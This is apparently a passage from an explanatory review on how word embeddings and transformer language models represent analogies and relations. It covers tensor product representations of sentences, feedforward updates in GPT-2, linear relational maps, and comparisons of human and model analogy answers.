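Some relations can't form parallelograms in any set of vectors, with or without a lens. Feucht and colleagues expected opposites to fail because if the same offset turned *possible* into *impossible* and *impossible* into *possible*, it would have to be zero.

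This argument is stronger for some lists than for others. The opposites in the Google set always run from the plain word to the one with a negative prefix, as in *likely* and *unlikely*. The offset never has to work in reverse, so a vector for "add a negative prefix" could in principle work for every pair. The impossibility therefore can't fully explain a poor score on this list. Feucht and colleagues also tested antonyms such as *wish* and *regret*, which have no natural order, so an offset that fits one pair may need to be reversed for the next.

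Relations that link many words to one have a similar difficulty. One of their tasks pairs a word with its first letter, such as *remember* with R. If *rabbit* had the same offset to R as *remember* does, then

R − *remember* = R − *rabbit*,

and *remember* and *rabbit* would have the same vector. The nearest-neighbour test can forgive small differences, so a many-to-one relation might still score well if its words were close together. But words that begin with R have little else in common, and the lens would have to shrink nearly all the differences between them. Many of these tasks failed, as did tasks that call for detailed knowledge, such as matching national parks to their locations.

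### Sentences as words in roles

The same arithmetic can be applied to whole sentences, where it needs much weaker assumptions about the words. For example, "the doctor helped the student" is to "the lawyer helped the student" as "the doctor called the nurse" is to "the lawyer called the nurse". Whether the arithmetic gives the fourth sentence depends on how a model combines the words of a sentence into one vector.

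The simplest way to represent a sentence as a vector is to add up its words' vectors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) that a plain sum loses word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. They propose that neural networks instead combine each word with its role in the sentence, such as subject or object, and add up the combinations. This is a tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, introduced in 1990.

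The tensor product of a word vector and a role vector is a table of every number in one multiplied by every number in the other. In the simplest case, the role vector for subjects is (1, 0) and the one for objects is (0, 1), and the effect is to give each role its own place in the sentence vector. Suppose *doctor* is (1, 2), *lawyer* is (3, 0), *student* is (0, 1) and *nurse* is (2, 5). If we put the subject in the first two places and the object in the last two, and leave out the verb, the sentences are:

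| Subject | Object | Sentence vector |
|---|---|---|
| *doctor* | *student* | (1, 2, 0, 1) |
| *lawyer* | *student* | (3, 0, 0, 1) |
| *doctor* | *nurse* | (1, 2, 2, 5) |
| *lawyer* | *nurse* | (3, 0, 2, 5) |

Changing the subject from *doctor* to *lawyer* adds (2, −2, 0, 0), whoever the object is, so the four sentences form an exact parallelogram. Changing the object from *doctor* to *lawyer* would instead add (0, 0, 2, −2), so the offset between the two words depends on their role in the sentence.

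In a real network the numbers aren't arranged so neatly. McCoy and colleagues allow for this by applying a matrix W and adding a constant vector *b*. If *s*, *v* and *o* are the vectors for the subject, verb and object, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the vectors for their roles, the sentence has the vector

h(s, v, o) = W(s ⊗ r₁ + v ⊗ r₂ + o ⊗ r₃) + b,

where ⊗ is the tensor product. Subtracting two sentences that differ only in their subject removes the verb, the object and *b*:

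h(*lawyer*, v, o) − h(*doctor*, v, o) = W((*lawyer* − *doctor*) ⊗ r₁).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *v* or *o*, so the offset is the same for every verb and object. Adding it to the vector for "the doctor called the nurse" gives exactly the vector for "the lawyer called the nurse". There is no need to exclude the input sentences from the search, because the result matches the correct sentence's vector and none of theirs.

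The analogy can still work if the sum is only approximate. If each sentence vector misses its ideal value by an independent error of length *e*, the formula for interference between words still applies, and the right sentence ranks above the starting one as long as *e* is less than about 0.71 times the length of the offset. Errors that depend on the combination of words are a greater problem when they are large. If a model gives "the lawyer called the nurse" a meaning beyond what its words contribute in their roles, adding the offset can't supply that extra meaning.

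### Evidence from newer models

To test whether networks use this structure, McCoy and colleagues train a second, much simpler model to imitate a network's hidden vectors. This model uses the formula above, and training can adjust only the word vectors, the role vectors, W and *b*. They then replace the network's own vector with the model's output and check whether the network still behaves the same way.

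They started with small networks that reverse a list of letters, then tested seven language models, including Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The formula approximated the hidden vectors well in all seven. They examined GPT-OSS in more detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, and replacing the model's vectors left its behaviour largely unchanged.

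One of their interventions is close to a sentence analogy, but with the network's behaviour as the test in place of a nearest neighbour. They start from the hidden vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and move *clever* from the role of describing the subject to that of describing the object. In the formula, this means adding

W(*clever* ⊗ (r_object − r_subject)),

where the two role vectors are those for adjectives. The network then behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is better evidence than a match between vectors alone, because it shows that the network uses the structure.

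A rival explanation is that the network has a separate, unrelated vector for every combination of word and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". Sentence analogies would still work, because the derivation needs only a sum with one term for each role. McCoy and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely because the network would have to learn a vector for every word in every role. They also trained their imitation on sentences in which *scientist* was never the subject, and it still gave good approximations when *scientist* was the subject. It couldn't have done this with a separate, unrelated vector for each combination.

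### Swapping a word is not a lexical relation

A successful sentence analogy is very weak evidence about whether *king* − *man* + *woman* gives *queen*. In the table of sentences, the vectors for *doctor* and *lawyer* were arbitrary. The four sentences would form an exact parallelogram with any other numbers, because the question supplies both words and the arithmetic only has to move one of them into a new sentence. In principle, a sentence analogy would work even in one of Bochkov's models, where a token's input vector is its ID number in binary, if the later layers added up the words by role.

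The *king* and *queen* analogy is a claim about the word vectors themselves. The arithmetic has to produce *queen*, which isn't in the question, from *king*, *man* and *woman*. The same algebra would guarantee this only if the model built each word from separate parts for rank and sex, as it builds a sentence from a subject and an object. The vector for *queen* could not then encode anything that rank and sex don't determine, such as its use in chess or in "queen bee". Readers can often understand a sentence from its words and their order, but a word's meaning and use include many such exceptions, and a language model has to learn them in order to predict text well.

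## How prompted models complete analogies

A prompted model's layers can work out the relation from the prompt and then add a vector suited to the particular word, so the model doesn't have to find *queen* by adding and subtracting stored vectors. Adapting the vector to each word would also let the model name opposites in both directions. Some of the steps between the prompt and the answer still look a lot like word2vec arithmetic.

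### From *Poland* to *Warsaw*

Merullo and colleagues traced these steps in models from 2022 and earlier, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They gave a model one worked example, such as the capital of France, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Their other tasks included capitalising a word and putting a verb into the past tense. After each layer, they scored the hidden state at the end of the prompt against the unembeddings, which shows which word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

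In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the early layers gave no meaningful word. *Poland* then became the top word, although the model was supposed to name a city. At layer 19, the feedforward network added a vector to the hidden state, and *Warsaw* replaced *Poland*. The remaining layers changed little.

If *h* is the hidden state just before this step, the result is

h + FFN(h).

The network computes its output from *h*, so it could in principle add a different vector for every country. To test for a general "capital of" vector, Merullo and colleagues took the update from the Polish example and inserted it into an unrelated text where the model was about to repeat the name of another country, such as *China*. The update pushed the prediction towards *Beijing*. If it had only encoded *Warsaw*, the model would have predicted *Warsaw*.

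The update was often too weak to change the model's answer. The expected word became the first choice in 7.8% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the task, and the effect was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, even 7.8% is far above chance, but one update clearly doesn't work equally well for every word. Perhaps each update combines a shared part with a part specific to the word, as the offsets between unembeddings do.

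Removing the feedforward networks from the later layers hurt accuracy when a model had to recall something from training, but had much less effect when it only had to copy a word from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues limit their finding to relations in which each word has one counterpart, such as a country and its capital.

The main difference from word2vec is that GPT-2 produces its "capital of" vector while processing the prompt. With word2vec, a researcher gets that vector by subtracting the vector for *Poland* from the vector for *Warsaw*, both taken from a fixed table. GPT-2 adds its vector to a hidden state that earlier layers have prepared, so its stored vectors don't have to form parallelograms.

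Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, offer a theory of why training produces this kind of addition. In a simplified version of their model, *a* stands for the concept of a capital and *b* for a particular place, and the two vectors are equally long and at right angles. The country is 0.1*a* + *b*, and its capital is *a* + *b*. Adding *a* to the country gives 1.1*a* + *b*, which has a cosine of 0.999 with the capital and 0.74 with the country. The result is therefore closer to the capital than to the starting word, whereas in word2vec the starting word is usually the closest if the question words are allowed as answers. This result assumes that a country and its capital share exactly the same *b*.

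Bu and colleagues prove that a small transformer can learn to extract *a* from the examples in a prompt if it trains on question-and-answer sentences. If it trains only on bare word pairs, it memorises details of the individual words instead. They restrict this account to some tasks with single-token answers and don't offer it as a general explanation of how language models recall facts.

### A linear map for each relation

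Adding the same vector to every subject is the simplest way to represent a relation. A linear map is more flexible because it can also stretch, shrink, rotate or delete parts of the subject's vector. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues compared the two in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J (2021), and used only facts that the model got right when prompted.

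For "Miles Davis plays the", they took the hidden state *s* at the last token of "Miles Davis" after an intermediate layer. They then tried to predict *o*, the final hidden state from which the model predicts *trumpet*, using

o ≈ βWs + b.

The matrix W describes how *o* changes when *s* changes slightly, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The vector *b* is the same for every subject. The number β scales W up, because W alone underestimated how much *o* changes from one subject to another. Faithfulness measures how often the formula gives the same next token as the full model.

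Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. It was 84–87% for capitals, depending on the wording of the prompt, and 92–93% for superlatives, but only 41–46% for people's occupations. With β = 2.25, the average over all relations was 59%.

The word2vec-style alternative, which Hernandez and colleagues call a translation, is *s* + *b*, where *b* is the average of *o* − *s*. It was less faithful than the full map for every type of relation. An invented example shows one thing a translation can't do. Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for trumpeters and −1 for guitarists, and the second is higher for jazz musicians. Miles Davis is at (1, 3) and Jimi Hendrix at (−1, −1). The output vectors are (1, 0) for *trumpet*, (−1, 0) for *guitar* and (0, 1) for *jazz*.

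| Method | Result for Miles Davis | Logit of *trumpet* | Logit of *jazz* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map that keeps only the first number | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Translation by the average difference, (0, −1) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |

The map deletes what the question doesn't ask about. The translation leaves most of it in place, so the model would answer *jazz*.

This comparison is consistent with the addition in GPT-2. Hernandez and colleagues started from the subject's position in the middle of the model, so their translation had to replace all the later layers. Merullo and colleagues examined a single late step, after earlier layers had already brought *Poland* to the position where the model gives its answer. The translation may also fail in some cases because the middle and final layers represent information differently, which would make a constant offset fail even for a regular relation.

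The linear map also failed for some relations. No method exceeded 6% on company CEOs, although GPT-J could name 69 of them when prompted. The relations with the worst results were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for a model to encode linearly at one layer, so it may need several layers to find the right one.

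The map had low faithfulness when applied to a subject's input embedding, so the early layers must add much of the information that the map uses. For the sport that a person plays, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17, after which its faithfulness fell sharply. The fall disappeared when Hernandez and colleagues removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came straight after the name. This is good evidence that late layers discard facts about a word when those facts don't help predict the next word. It also supports this explanation for Llama-2's poor results on relations of meaning in its last layer.

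### Tests on newer models

Linear maps still work for some relations and fail for others in recent models. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on OLMo 3 7B. Faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals (21 of 24 countries) and 7.5% for people's fathers. The figure for fathers may exaggerate the problem because the test also included facts that the model got wrong, which Hernandez and colleagues had excluded. The model's guess about the father of someone it has learned little about may not follow any regular pattern.

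They propose that a relation is easy to decode when the subject readily suggests the answer. To measure this, they built a second map from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", using no information about the relation, and checked how highly it ranked the model's own answer. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69, including 0.66 in Qwen3 8B and 0.55 in Qwen3.8 27B. The pattern is weaker for relations with very few possible answers, where a map can do well by elimination.

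Rohweder and colleagues also split the formula into a constant for the relation and a term for the subject, then exchanged the subject terms between relations. For example, they combined the constant for capitals with the subject term from the formula for largest cities. They used countries whose capital is not their largest city, so the two answers always differ. The table shows how often each combination gave the correct answer:

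| Relation | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's subject term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Country's largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The constant for capitals still produced capitals when the subject term came from a different relation. The computation is therefore closer to addition than the formula suggests, with one vector for the relation and another for what the model associates with the subject. But both vectors come from the model's processing, and the subject vector is a transformed hidden state rather than a stored word vector. The sum also gave only 12 of the 22 capitals, while the full model gave all 22.

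Some high scores for linear maps mean very little, because both studies count only the first token of an answer. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo which universities 91 people had attended, it began 54 of its answers with "University". A map can match all 54 by predicting that word, without identifying any of the universities.

How linear a relation is also depends on the model. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) took a model's hidden state for a sentence, without any question, and trained linear probes to predict from it how the model would answer a question about the sentence. For questions about tense, the probe's probabilities differed from the model's by an average of 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Gemma 2 2B, on a measure where zero is a perfect match. The results also varied with the layer and the wording of the question.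 These probes choose among a few fixed answers, such as past, present and future, which is much easier than picking a word from the whole vocabulary.

The order of the steps may not be universal either. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, asked Qwen, Llama and Gemma models which continents countries are in. They took the difference between hidden states for pairs such as Kenya and China and removed the part that encoded the continent, which left a direction for which country the question was about. In a Qwen model, reversing this direction while the continent information was still forming changed both that information in later layers and the answer. This fits the idea that the model first identifies the subject and then retrieves the fact. Gemma showed a partly similar pattern, but Llama had no sustained range of layers with this effect.

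### When the prompt doesn't name the relation

A prompt that asks for a capital names the relation, but in "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", the model has to infer the relation from the first pair, as 3CosAdd does by subtraction. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) studied such prompts in Llama-2-13B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. They kept only analogies for which the model could state both facts but couldn't give the answer without the first pair. For each model, they sampled 500 that it got right and 500 that it got wrong.

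Lee and colleagues then blocked the last position in the prompt from drawing on particular words. Blocking *Persuasion* had little effect, but blocking *Jane Austen* or *1984* in the middle and upper layers reduced accuracy noticeably. By those layers, the hidden state for *Jane Austen* seems to hold what the model needs from the first pair. They could often decode the relation "author of" from this state when the model answered correctly, but much less often when it was wrong. Information about the individual names and titles was present in both cases.

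To find out why models fail, Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair in each failed analogy with one from a successful analogy about the same relation. This fixed 32% to 38% of the errors, so in these cases the model had probably failed to infer the relation. For the rest, they copied the hidden state of the second term, such as *Jane Austen*, to the position of the word "as". This fixed 26% to 38% of the remaining errors. These figures come from the best combination of layers for each model, so they are somewhat optimistic. Models can therefore encode both facts and infer the relation, yet still fail to apply it to the new word.

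### Answers that fit a parallelogram in GloVe

A model's answers can also form parallelograms in a vector space that the model doesn't use. Liu and colleagues, whose paper defends the parallelogram theory of analogy, compared answers to 846 problems from people and from six language models, including GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 235B. Each model answered every problem 40 times, using four wordings, which produced 203,040 answers. The 26,265 human answers came from a 2020 study.

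Liu and colleagues placed all the words in the same GloVe space and ranked its 2.2 million words by closeness to the computed point. The top 0.1% of this ranking, about 2,200 words, contained 86% of the models' answers and 78% of the people's. The models' answers therefore fit the parallelogram better than the people's, but being in the top 0.1% is a far looser standard than the nearest-neighbour test. The top-ranked word matched only 6.3% of the models' answers and 4.8% of the people's.

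Ranking words only by their similarity to the third word of the problem, as in the baseline that returns the nearest neighbour of *king*, captured even more of the answers. It put 89% of the models' answers and 84% of the people's in the top 0.1%. The parallelogram did better among the highest ranks, up to about the 80th word for models and the 33rd for people.

The parallelogram was more useful for predicting which answers people considered good. Liu and colleagues had 390 people rate how well answers preserved the relation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers from five of the six models received higher average ratings than the human answers, though the largest difference was 0.18 points. The models' advantage was greater on problems where their answers made the offsets in GloVe more parallel, but not on problems where their answers were closer to the third word. For "*diary* is to *person*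 as *crown* is to what?", raters preferred the models' *monarch* to *king*, the best human answer.

Much of the difference between people and models arose because people's answers varied more. The most common answer to a problem made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of the models'. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model's answers were rated significantly better than people's, and most models' answers were no longer significantly more parallel. The settings for the four open-weight models also excluded unlikely words, which probably removed some poor answers.

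Liu and colleagues tested the models' internal vectors separately from their word choices. They measured how parallel the offsets were in the hidden states of the four open-weight models and checked how well this predicted the human ratings. The strength of the relationship, on a scale where zero means none, was 0.193 in GloVe but only 0.094 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.033 to 0.041 in the other three models. In the language models, it was weaker still when the words appeared inside the analogy instead of alone. The figures for these models combine many layers and use unfiltered hidden states, so they could miss regular offsets that a filter like the concept lens would reveal. But they provide no evidence that the models choose better analogies because their own vectors form better parallelograms.
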